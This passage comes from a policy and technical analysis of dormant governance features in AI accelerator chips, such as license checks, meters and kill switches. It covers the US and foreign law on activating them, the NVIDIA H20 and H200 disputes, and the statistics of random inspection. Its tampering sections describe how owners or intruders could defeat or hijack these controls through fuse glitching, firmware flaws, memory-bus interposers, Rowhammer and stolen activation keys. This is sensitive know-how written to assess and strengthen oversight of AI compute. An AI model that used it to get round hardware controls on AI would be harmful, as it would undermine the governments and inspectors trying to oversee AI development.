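The distinction between old and new equipment reflects whether the requirement was imposed before or after the sale. The government offered to pay companies that bought equipment before the law took effect because they could not have planned for it, whereas companies that bought later knew what the equipment had to do.

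A version of CALEA for accelerators would need one provision to require the dormant feature and another to set out when the government may activate it. The second would be harder to write. A judge can decide whether there is enough evidence to wiretap one person, but a cap on training would affect every owner of a covered chip, including many who are not suspected of anything. Congress would have to decide what danger justifies activation, who must find that the danger exists, and when the order expires. If Congress required the feature but left these rules for later, buyers would again not know the limits of the government's power to activate it.

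An unused capability also needs protection, and CALEA is less clear about who must protect it. In January 2025, after Chinese hackers had broken into several US carriers, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. The commission, under a new majority, withdrew the ruling that November. A law on dormant features should state expressly who must secure them against unlawful access.

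### Property, compensation and due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. An owner could argue that activation takes part of the chip. The claim is strongest if the order physically changes the property. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York owed a landlord compensation because its law let a cable company attach small boxes and wires to her building, however little space they occupied. The Court applied the same principle to movable property in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when the government demanded part of a farmer's raisin crop.

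The government would reply that it had only regulated how owners use their chips and had taken nothing. Courts usually judge regulations by the test in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Owners often lose under this test. The Supreme Court said in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of commercial goods should expect that new regulations might make those goods worthless.

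The design of the feature could affect the result. Writing an antifuse permanently changes the owner's chip, which makes the case look more like *Loretto*, while loading a rule that a later update can remove looks more like ordinary regulation. A license check that stops a chip completely causes a larger economic loss than a cap that affects only the biggest training runs. These points are predictions, since no court has considered any of them for a chip.

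What the owner knew at the time of purchase may matter more. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide company objected to the government's use and disclosure of trade secrets it had submitted to get its products approved. The Court found that the company had a possible claim for data submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but none for data submitted after Congress changed the law, because it then knew the terms and chose to apply anyway. A buyer who accepts a published activation clause is in the same position as the company after that change, and would have a much weaker claim than a buyer whose chip turns out to have an undisclosed feature.

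The cost of losing could be large. If US companies own 2 million of the 5 million chips in the earlier example, and activation reduces the value of each $50,000 chip by 10%, full compensation would be $10 billion. Congress could set aside money in advance, as it did for CALEA, or exempt chips sold before the law took effect and accept lower coverage.

Due process separately requires, in general, notice and a chance to respond before the government deprives a particular person of property, although in an emergency the hearing can come afterward. A rule that applies to everyone does not require a hearing for each person, so a general cap on training would need only a valid law, while refusing a license to one owner would also require this process. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a federal appeals court reviewed a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company give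 up wind farm projects near a US Navy site. The court held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. An activation authority that denies licenses would therefore need an appeals procedure, which has to work quickly if the owner's chips are idle.

Metering may also count as a search, because it reports what a company has computed. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest records on demand, because hotels had no opportunity to challenge a request before complying. A meter that automatically sent detailed records to the government once activated could face the same objection. A meter that reported only whether a chip had exceeded a limit would reveal less and be easier to defend.

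### Chips and laws abroad

US constitutional protections mostly do not help a foreign company whose chips are outside the United States. The Supreme Court said in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign citizens outside US territory do not have rights under the US Constitution. A foreign company with chips in the United States has more protection, as the *Ralls* case shows. The US government would therefore face fewer constitutional obstacles to ordering activation in foreign data centers than in domestic ones, but it would have much more trouble enforcing the order.

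The law of the country where the chips are located could also prohibit activation. In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to interfere with a computer without authorization if the aim is to impair its operation. A British owner who downloads and installs an activation update has probably authorized it. A manufacturer that hid the activation in a routine security fix would be at much greater legal risk. A clause in the purchase contract that clearly authorized activation would protect the manufacturer, which is another reason to disclose the feature before sale.

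The United Kingdom has a broader version of CALEA. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants. An independent judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the authorities need a separate warrant to use the capability. The law can apply to companies outside the country. An accelerator manufacturer probably does not count as a telecommunications operator, but a cloud company that runs accelerators might.

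Companies may not reveal these notices without permission. In February 2025, newspapers reported that Apple had received one covering its encrypted cloud backups, and Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to new British users. In April, the tribunal hearing Apple's challenge rejected the government's request to keep even the basic details of the case secret. Under a similar secrecy rule for chips, a dormant feature would be no different from a backdoor, because the buyer could not learn that it existed.

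Chinese law creates a more direct conflict. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organizations to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets the victims sue. A manufacturer with offices in China could break Chinese law by sending an activation order that US law required. Immunity under the Defense Production Act would not bind a Chinese court. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's criticism of the proposed US legislation in July, after the move to put the three chip bills in the defense bill.

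The June version of the Chip Security Act addresses a milder form of this problem by requiring Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries that restrict data exports or protect data privacy, and to allow flexible approaches there. That might be enough for a location check, which reveals little. But if one government ordered activation and another forbade it, the manufacturer would still have to choose which country's penalties to accept.

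### Giving a treaty domestic force

An international agreement could remove that conflict between the countries that joined it, but signing one would not by itself oblige a US manufacturer or owner to do anything. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that many approved treaties still have no effect in US courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and that the president cannot make that law alone. The president could instead make an agreement that ordinary majorities in both houses approve by statute, and that statute could include the domestic rules.

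The Chemical Weapons Convention is a helpful precedent because it lets international inspectors visit private factories. The Senate approved it in April 1997, and Congress passed the implementing law about 18 months later, in October 1998. That law requires the government to obtain a warrant if a site's owner refuses an inspection. An agreement on accelerators would need similar rules for owners who refused to activate a feature. If countries left domestic laws until after they had negotiated the treaty, the delay could be as long as the time a dormant feature was supposed to save.

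US courts might not enforce an activation decision made by an international group of key holders. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets its member countries agree on further limits after joining. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that these later decisions were not binding law that US courts could enforce. A US chip owner could make the same argument against a treaty body's vote to activate a cap, even though the chip would accept the signatures as valid. Congress could avoid this problem by setting the cap and the conditions for activation in the implementing law, and leaving the treaty body to decide whether those conditions are met. Congress would still have to provide for compensation and appeals, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution's protections.

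## Tampering with a feature before it is activated

A lawful activation order with enough signatures has no effect on a chip whose dormant feature no longer works. By the time the order arrives, the owner may have had the chip for years, in a building that only the owner's staff can enter. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip security has mostly aimed to protect users from outsiders, whereas the user of a chip with governance features may be the attacker. Research on such attacks covers features that are already active, so applying it to dormant ones requires some inference.

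Dormancy helps an attacker mainly by hiding successful tampering. If an owner breaks an active license check, the authority may notice that the owner has stopped requesting licenses while the chips keep drawing power. A dormant check requires no license, so a chip with a broken check behaves like an intact one until activation. Failed attempts are also easy to hide, because a chip ruined by tampering looks like one that failed in ordinary use. If the attacker finds a flaw in the first year and keeps it secret, the manufacturer may not fix it before the activation order arrives.

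Dormancy also makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether tampering has worked. Someone who defeats an active limit sees the result immediately, but an owner who tampers with a dormant license check sees no change and may not find out until a real order arrives. A well-funded attacker could get around this by sacrificing spare chips to experiments. A test mode would also help the attacker by showing how an altered chip responds.

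### Disabling a feature and hijacking it

An owner who expects a cap on training wants the feature to stay off permanently, and has the chips at hand and doesn't need the authority's keys. A criminal group or hostile state might instead want to activate the feature on someone else's chips. It would need a way into the data center, plus either valid signatures or a flaw that makes the chip accept false ones. If a hijacked license check stopped all 5 million chips in the earlier example, the idle time would cost $170 million a day, or $34 per chip.

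A defense against one of these attacks can make the other easier. A latch that closes easily is hard for an owner to block, but an intruder or an electrical fault could close it more easily too. An enclosure that disables the chip when opened deters the owner, but a saboteur with a few minutes of physical access could use it to destroy the chip.

Petrie designed his off-switch mainly to resist a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows $100,000 per chip, twice the price of a new one, to unlock 10,000 chips, or $10,000 per chip to unlock 100,000. He treats a government that openly attacks its own chips as a harder case.

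### The parts at risk

| Part | How an attack could keep the feature off | How an attack could activate it without authority | Must the attacker repeat it on every chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | A copied key could sign false reports that the feature is intact | Little use | Yes, if every chip has its own key |
| Activation keys | Destroying enough of them prevents a valid order | Stealing enough of them allows a false one | No |
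| Fuses and latch | The latch never closes, or the chip ignores it | The latch closes without an order | Usually |
| Firmware | A flaw lets the owner skip the check | A flaw lets a false order pass | No, if the attack needs only software |
| Counters | The count stays too low | The count rises too fast and the chip reaches its limit early | Yes for physical attacks, no for software |
| Communication path | The owner blocks the order | An intruder delivers a false or outdated order | No, one network can serve thousands of chips |
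| Supply chain | Someone weakens or omits the feature before sale | Someone adds a hidden way to activate it | No, if the change is in the design |

A written fuse is permanent, but an attacker may be able to interfere with the signal that carries its state to the rest of the chip. Petrie lists brief electrical or laser disturbances and direct edits to the circuits as possible attacks. He considers the disturbances usually unreliable, even against a single security mechanism. The most common editing tools are also too coarse for the small features of current accelerators. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that the microscopes and ion beams used for such edits are getting cheaper. A single latch is also a much easier target than the thousands of separate blocks in Petrie's design.

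If the chip ships with finished but locked firmware, an owner who manages to read it could have years to look for mistakes, whereas an attacker can't examine firmware that hasn't been written yet. In a dormant meter, the weak point is the control that holds its count at zero before activation. An attacker who made that control permanent would keep the count at zero after activation without having to falsify any readings.

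Supply-chain risk depends partly on where the manufacturer adds the feature. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the guarantee processor is on the main chip, the factory prints both from the same mask, so it is harder to divert chips before they get the feature. Adding a separate device later creates another point at which chips could go missing. An accelerator's complexity makes it harder for an attacker to find a particular circuit, but O'Gara and colleagues note that it also makes it harder for inspectors to find malicious changes.

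### How far one successful attack can spread

Software attacks spread furthest, because anyone can copy a working program. For example, in February 2021 NVIDIA released the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed when it detected Ethereum mining. NVIDIA said that a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the firmware protected the limiter. The next month, NVIDIA published a test driver that removed the limiter on some cards because it mistakenly contained internal development code. The company withdrew the driver and revised the limiter. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards.

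The limiter was active from the day of sale, so miners could test every attempt to defeat it, and they stood to earn more money immediately if they succeeded. Owners of a chip with a dormant feature have less reason to tamper with it until they expect it to be activated. But NVIDIA disabled the limiter by mistake, without any attacker. A manufacturer could similarly sign firmware that accidentally disables a dormant feature, and nobody might notice because the feature is not yet in use.

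NVIDIA also sold a card with the opposite restriction, the CMP 170HX. This mining card was related to the A100 data center GPU but had most of its memory switched off. It was on sale for $4,500 by October 2021 (Tyson, 2021, *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500*). In 2026, a free software modification made 64 gigabytes of memory available on a card sold with 8, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*.

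That November, Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack* reported that an engineer had then removed the remaining limits with a physical attack that altered fuses. *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) put the cost of the equipment at $8 to $10. Of the ten cards the engineer examined, nine had 80 gigabytes of working memory and one had 64. In early tests, unlocked cards scored about 18% higher than a standard A100 in one type of arithmetic, because they also gained processing units that NVIDIA switches off in the A100. A mistake during the attack can permanently disable the card.

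The restrictions on the CMP 170HX lasted about five years, longer than an accelerator stays useful for the most advanced AI work. This is weak evidence that a dormant feature would last as long, since few people had a reason to attack an old mining card until memory for AI became valuable. The case does show that a setting fixed by fuses at the factory may not be permanent.

Having to repeat a physical attack on every chip slows the attacker but may not stop a large owner. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for data center use. Suppose a technician can alter ten accelerators a day. A cluster of 100,000 would take one technician 10,000 working days. If the owner waited for an activation order and then had a 90-day license interval to finish the work, or about 64 working days, the job would need 157 technicians. If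 the owner instead used three years of dormancy, 14 would be enough. If the work ruined 2% of the chips, the owner would lose $100 million of equipment, which might be acceptable to a government but not to most companies.

### The Greek wiretapping case

Intruders hijacked an inactive feature in Greece in 2004 and 2005. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the case from parliamentary testimony, technical documents and interviews.

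Vodafone Greece ran its mobile network on Ericsson telephone switches. In early 2003, Vodafone upgraded the switches' software to a version that included code for copying calls to a police line, but it had not bought the separate program that staff would use to enter court orders and manage the taps. Schneier (2006), in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that an operator had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords needed to activate interception.

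The intruders did not need any of these. Between August 4 and 10, 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, they installed their own software on three switches. It altered 29 of about 1,760 blocks of code and called the interception functions directly. The switches sent copies of calls to a group of other cellphones. The roughly 100 targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, and a US embassy employee. The software hid itself from the list of active programs. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that it also falsified the checks that technicians run before an upgrade.

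On January 24, 2005, the intruders updated their software and accidentally interfered with text messages. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate the failures, and Ericsson reported the unauthorized software on March 4, about seven months after the intruders installed it. Vodafone removed it within days, which probably warned the intruders. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in July 2007, nobody had established who was responsible.

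Vodafone had the code that could intercept calls but lacked the management program, which would have made the intrusion easier to discover. The program keeps a list of the taps that staff have requested, which an auditor can compare with the taps actually running in the switch. A chip manufacturer could make a similar mistake by postponing the audit software for a dormant feature until activation because it seems unnecessary before then.

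An accelerator would be harder to alter in the same way. Ericsson designed its switches to accept code changes while running, so that telephone service would not stop. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, hardware prevents firmware changes between resets, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). An intruder would need a flaw in the signed firmware or access to the signing process.

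Ericsson found the unauthorized code by using other equipment to examine copies of the switches' memory. An inspector who relied on the switch's own commands would have received false answers. A chip that reports on its own dormant feature could also give false answers if someone has tampered with it, so at least part of the check should take place outside the chip.

### What current hardware resists

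Recent attacks on confidential computing are the best public evidence of how well current hardware resists tampering by its owner. Confidential computing isolates and encrypts data while a processor works on it, so that even the server's operator cannot read it. It uses many of the parts that a dormant feature would need, including device keys, signed firmware and attestation.

In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. They recovered secret keys by attaching a device to the server's memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The device cost less than $1,000 to build from ordinary parts. The researchers could also use the keys to defeat the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs, because that attestation relies on a protected environment in the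 server's main processor.

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. This position is understandable for a product that protects a cloud customer from hackers and dishonest administrators, but it would not be acceptable for a feature meant to restrict the company that owns the server.

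*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the weakness to memory encryption that always gives the same result for the same data at the same address. Correcting it would mean changing the encryption circuits in the processor, and the paper concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. It also notes that servers in a guarded data center are safer because the attacker must install a device on each machine. However, guards may not protect a dormant feature, because they may work for the attacker.

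The TEE.fail attack extracted keys from the server's processor, not from inside the GPU. An activation authority could therefore reduce its exposure by checking the accelerator's own signature without relying on that processor. There is less public research on whether a laboratory attack could extract the GPU's key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, excludes attackers who open the chip's package to probe the connections or memory inside.

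Some attacks on memory need only software. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads parts of memory so often that neighboring bits change. NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting memory as a defense for a year. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) then reported that a new attack, GPUThor, had defeated it on the company's workstation GPUs. A designer should therefore not keep a dormant feature's rules or counts in the GPU's ordinary memory.

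Current accelerators are reasonably good at stopping an owner who only replaces the server's software. An owner who opens the server has a much better chance of succeeding, and processor makers do not promise to prevent this kind of tampering.

### Self-tests, attestation and enclosures

A self-test can reveal that a dormant feature has failed or that someone has clumsily disabled it. As with attestation, the chip would sign the result together with a fresh random number. The test order must differ from a real activation order, or someone could save a test signature and misuse it.

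Testing the signature check alone is not enough, because an attacker could leave it working but disconnect it from the gate that stops the chip. The test also has to close the gate briefly and confirm that the chip stops. Even then, it would not cover an antifuse latch, the part an attacker would most want to disable.

Attestation could also report the state of the feature's fuses and the version of its locked firmware. NVIDIA discovered by accident that its existing attestation already detects one kind of fuse change. The company repairs faulty memory on certain Hopper GPUs by writing fuses that permanently switch off the bad channels. The repair changed the measurements that attestation checks, so working GPUs could fail attestation with some driver versions. NVIDIA had to explain that these failures did not indicate a security vulnerability. Attestation for a dormant feature would need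 reference values for every legitimate repair, or honest owners would be falsely accused of tampering.

NVIDIA describes attestation as independent confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". But attestation can confirm only what the chip measures. If someone cut the connection between the latch and the gate, the fuses and firmware would still match their reference values.

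An enclosure makes such physical changes harder to hide. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to interfere with it, and tamper-resistant if it stops only some attackers. A tamper-evident seal may deter a company that would lose its supplier if an inspector caught it. The seal does little against a government that no longer cares about being caught. Stopping such a government requires the stronger enclosure, which disables the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version that needs no battery while the chip is off. The device derives a key from tiny manufacturing variations in its enclosure. Damaging the enclosure changes those variations, so the device can no longer recover the key. If the chip needs that key to start, breaking in disables it.

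These enclosures are unproven on accelerators. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other small devices, whereas an accelerator uses hundreds of watts and its enclosure has to let the heat out. False alarms also matter at scale. If one enclosure in 10,000 gave a false alarm each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have ten a year, and any of them could interrupt a training run. Five million chips would have 500 a year, and if each alarm destroyed a $50,000 chip, the annual loss would be $25 million.

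Using several designs would limit the damage from a single flaw. If a manufacturer divided its chips equally among three versions of the latch, an attack that worked on only one would expose a third of the chips. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest having different protections check each other, so that an attacker could not study and defeat them one at a time. Both measures would increase the cost of design and testing, and a manufacturer might not accept the extra cost for a dormant feature.

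### Random inspection

Inspectors do not have to check every chip. Suppose an owner has altered a fraction f of the chips, and inspectors choose m of them at random. The chance that one chosen chip is sound is 1 − f, so the chance that all m are sound is (1 − f)^m. The probability of finding at least one altered chip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^m

If 5% of the chips are altered, 59 checks give

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.951, or about 95%

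The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of chips altered and barely on the total number of chips, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. The formula assumes that a check always detects the alteration. If a check detects it with probability d, df replaces f in the formula. A test that detects half of the altered chips would lower the chance of finding at least one in 59 checks from 95% to 78%. A test that does not examine the altered part would find nothing, however many chips the inspectors chose.

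| Altered chips among 5 million | Share altered | Checks for a 95% chance, if every check detects the alteration | Checks if only half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 250,000 | 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 100,000 | 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,995 |

The last row matches the smallest number of chips that Petrie's design is meant to protect. Finding alterations this rare takes many more checks, but inspectors can do better by sampling each owner's chips separately. If they checked 59 chips from each of the 20 largest owners, or 1,180 in all, they would have about a 95% chance of catching any given one that had altered 5% of its chips.

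Inspectors must choose the chips themselves, preferably by serial number from the manufacturer's records, because an owner would present only untampered ones. They would also need a rule for how many selected chips the owner could report as broken or missing. Finally, they would have to verify each chip's device key to make sure the owner had not substituted another chip.

A chip that fails the test needs a second check, because the failure may be a false alarm. If the test wrongly fails 1% of sound chips, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 59 sound chips will fail. The inspectors could repeat the test and send any chip that fails again to a laboratory.

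Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a statistical sample of manufactured chips to detect unauthorized changes made in the supply chain. Inspectors could do the same with chips already in use, or permanently close the latch on each sampled chip to see whether the latch works. At $50,000 a chip, replacing 59 sampled chips would cost about $3 million, and replacing 1,497 about $75 million. Although expensive, closing the latch on a sample tests the one part a repeatable self-test has to leave out.

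### How much checking a dormant feature can bear

A feature that is tested regularly to show that it works is partly active. Suppose every chip had to run a ten-minute test each month. That would take two hours a year, which costs about $2.83 per chip at $34 a day, or $14 million a year for 5 million chips. Operating an active feature in the earlier example cost $10 per chip a year, or $50 million, so the tests would cancel more than a quarter of the saving from dormancy, before counting the staff and servers needed to collect the results.

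Regular reports would also break the promise that a dormant chip sends no data. Even a pass or fail result shows that the chip exists, that it is running and which owner submitted the result. The owner could instead run the tests and keep the signed results until someone had a legal right to see them. This would preserve more privacy, but an owner who had disabled the feature could stop testing. A chip that enforced the schedule by shutting down after a missed test would already have a license interval.

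Random inspection interferes less, because checking 1,497 chips out of 5 million means more than 99.9% of them can remain strictly dormant. But the inspectors need access to the site, and an owner preparing to break an agreement may refuse to let them in. A refusal would at least warn the other parties, unlike a silent failure.

Inspection results also become outdated. Fifty technicians who each altered ten chips a day could finish a cluster of 100,000 in 200 working days. If they started just after an annual inspection, they would finish before the next one. If inspections were quarterly, they would have altered about a third of the chips by the next one, and checking ten chips at random would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one altered chip, if the test could detect the change.

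## Why buyers distrust dormant features and how sellers have responded

Most buyers of AI accelerators would never tamper with a dormant feature, but many would still prefer a chip without one. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. The chip contains a function that could report on it, slow it or stop it.
2. Someone other than the owner decides when that function takes effect.
3. The owner does not know what rules that person or agency will impose.
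4. A flaw or a stolen key could let someone else use the function too.

The buyer concludes that a government or a criminal could later take away part of what the buyer has paid for.

The timing of that loss may matter more than its average size. Suppose a company owns 100,000 accelerators, and each has a 4% chance of breaking within four years. The company expects to lose about 4,000, a few at a time, and can keep spares. If there is instead a 4% chance that an activation order stops the whole fleet, the average loss is still 4,000. But the spares would stop too, perhaps during a dispute in which nobody would sell the company replacements.

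A business that rents out GPUs might accept this risk for a lower price. If a $50,000 chip had lost half its value by the time it stopped working, a 4% risk of losing the remaining $25,000 would be an expected loss of $1,000, or 2% of the price. A defense ministry might refuse at any discount, because it would need the chips most during that dispute.

Disclosure before sale answers the premises unevenly:

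| Premise | What disclosure changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The function exists | The buyer can take it into account in the price and the contract | The function is still there, and the seller may not have disclosed everything |
| The owner does not control activation | The buyer learns who does, and how many approvals an order needs | The owner still has no vote |
| Future rules are unknown | Published limits rule out some of them | A later government can change a limit that exists only on paper |
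| A flaw could let others in | Outside researchers can look for flaws | Attackers can read the same documents |

Disclosure does least to address the second premise. A buyer may learn that five of seven named governments must approve an order, but this is little comfort if the buyer's own government is not among the seven. Disclosure can also reduce sales, because buyers who had assumed the chip was ordinary learn that it isn't.

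### The H20 dispute

The best-documented case of this distrust involves a chip that, according to NVIDIA, had no dormant governance features. On May 5, 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, planned a bill directing the Commerce Department to require location technology in AI chips. The House version of the Chip Security Act followed ten days later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). That month, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

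NVIDIA designed the H20, a data center GPU, for China to stay within US export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in 2025 and then relented. About two weeks later, on July 31, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over concerns that someone could track H20 chips and turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. In its notice, the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Congress had not passed a bill requiring them, and NVIDIA had announced no new hardware, so the proposal alone seems to have been enough to raise suspicion.

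The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. NVIDIA told a Chinese newspaper the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to access or control them remotely. Chinese experts warned in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) that a confirmed backdoor would badly damage the company's business worldwide.

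NVIDIA followed in August with its public statement against backdoors and kill switches. On August 12, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government and national security work.

The next dispute was over the H200, a more powerful GPU. In December 2025, President Trump said NVIDIA could sell it to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of each sale. In January, the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to Lawfare. In March, two senior Democrats said they had reviewed the first license, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026). But the commerce secretary testified in April that no H200s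 had gone to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026).

By May, the US government had approved about ten Chinese companies as buyers, but China's planning agency also had to approve each purchase. In August, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* cited a report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The Chinese government wanted the companies to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong. About 600,000 H200s were in storage there by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

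On November 17, NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter ending October 25, but was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke only of "national security dynamics" changing the company's market. The halt is weak evidence of buyer distrust because several other causes could explain it.

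### Separating distrust from trade policy

US export controls kept the H200 out of China until December 2025, but they do not explain most of the shortfall after that. Lawfare calculated that the January rule, which capped each chip's shipments to China at half its US sales, would have let in nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. A July news report cited by AsiaOne said Beijing would probably approve fewer than 200,000, less than a quarter of what the US rule allowed.

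Beijing's motives are harder to separate. Officials wanted companies to use imported chips for training and Chinese ones for inference, which means running finished models. They might have chosen this split to build up the domestic chip industry, since China's weaker chips can already handle much inference. They might also have feared remote shutdown, because an interrupted inference service fails its users immediately, while a training run can resume later.

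The guidance on the H20 is better evidence of distrust because it focused on government and security work, where a hidden function would do the most harm. But a policy of buying Chinese chips would also be easiest to start with state buyers, so the guidance may partly reflect that goal.

Chinese companies showed much less fear than their government. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful NVIDIA card, with a combined list price above $35 billion. These buyers may have believed NVIDIA's denial, or needed the computing power too much to care. Their orders do not show how they would react to a chip whose seller admitted it had a dormant feature.

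A dormant feature would add a new risk for buyers, because an activated license check could stop chips that a company has used for years, while an export ban only stops future deliveries. Washington's restrictions on sales since 2022 had already given Beijing reason to reduce its dependence on US suppliers. Dormant features would extend that reason to chips already in use.

NVIDIA can absorb the loss of China. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of NVIDIA's $115.8 billion in revenue for the quarter, which had more than doubled in a year. A smaller loss could undo the financial case for a dormant feature. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong were worth $25,000 each, the stockpile would be worth $15 billion. If fear of hidden features caused only 5% of the holdup, $750 million of sales would be at risk. In the earlier cost example, $500 million in lost sales was enough to make the feature not worth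 including.

### The industry's case

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents NVIDIA, AMD and other chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. The SIA has also argued that rushing to require unproven security features "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies", as *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported. This concern about trust would apply even if the tracking worked perfectly, because foreign buyers might still choose other chips.

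NVIDIA also argues that built-in kill switches are a security risk. In its August 2025 statement, it called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because one flaw could shut down a whole system. It compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The company accepts functions like remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use them.

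NVIDIA's parking brake comparison fits a dormant license check well, because the buyer would not control the check even if the seller disclosed it, but it fits poorly for a dormant meter, which cannot stop the chip. NVIDIA also mentions GPUs in medical scanners and air traffic radar, where a shutdown could kill people. A rule limited to data center accelerators would exclude many of those uses, though some hospitals and public services rely on data centers.

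NVIDIA has also questioned whether tracking is necessary. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service, could prevent smuggling, the company did not answer directly but replied that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion" of its controlled products. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in two years, and NVIDIA has since promoted the same software as a tool against smuggling.

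Foster's account undercuts the claim that tracking is infeasible. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on November 12, 2026, he said he had discussed technical safeguards with NVIDIA's representatives. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. Foster cosponsored the bill, so he has an interest in showing that tracking is feasible, and he said the company never put anything in writing.

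Other evidence supports Foster on location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says working prototypes already run on H100s. The SIA and Foster could both be right if NVIDIA can build the check and a smaller manufacturer can't. But infeasibility is no longer a convincing objection to location checks on NVIDIA's own chips. Foster's account doesn't cover whether a license check would work or whether foreign buyers would accept one.

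Foster also said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. Someone would have to verify the license before the chip could connect. For a wary buyer, this confirms the third premise, because Foster, one of the main sponsors of a location requirement, was planning an operating license before the first bill had passed. A buyer who accepts a feature for one purpose cannot assume that lawmakers will stop there.

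### What supporters offer buyers

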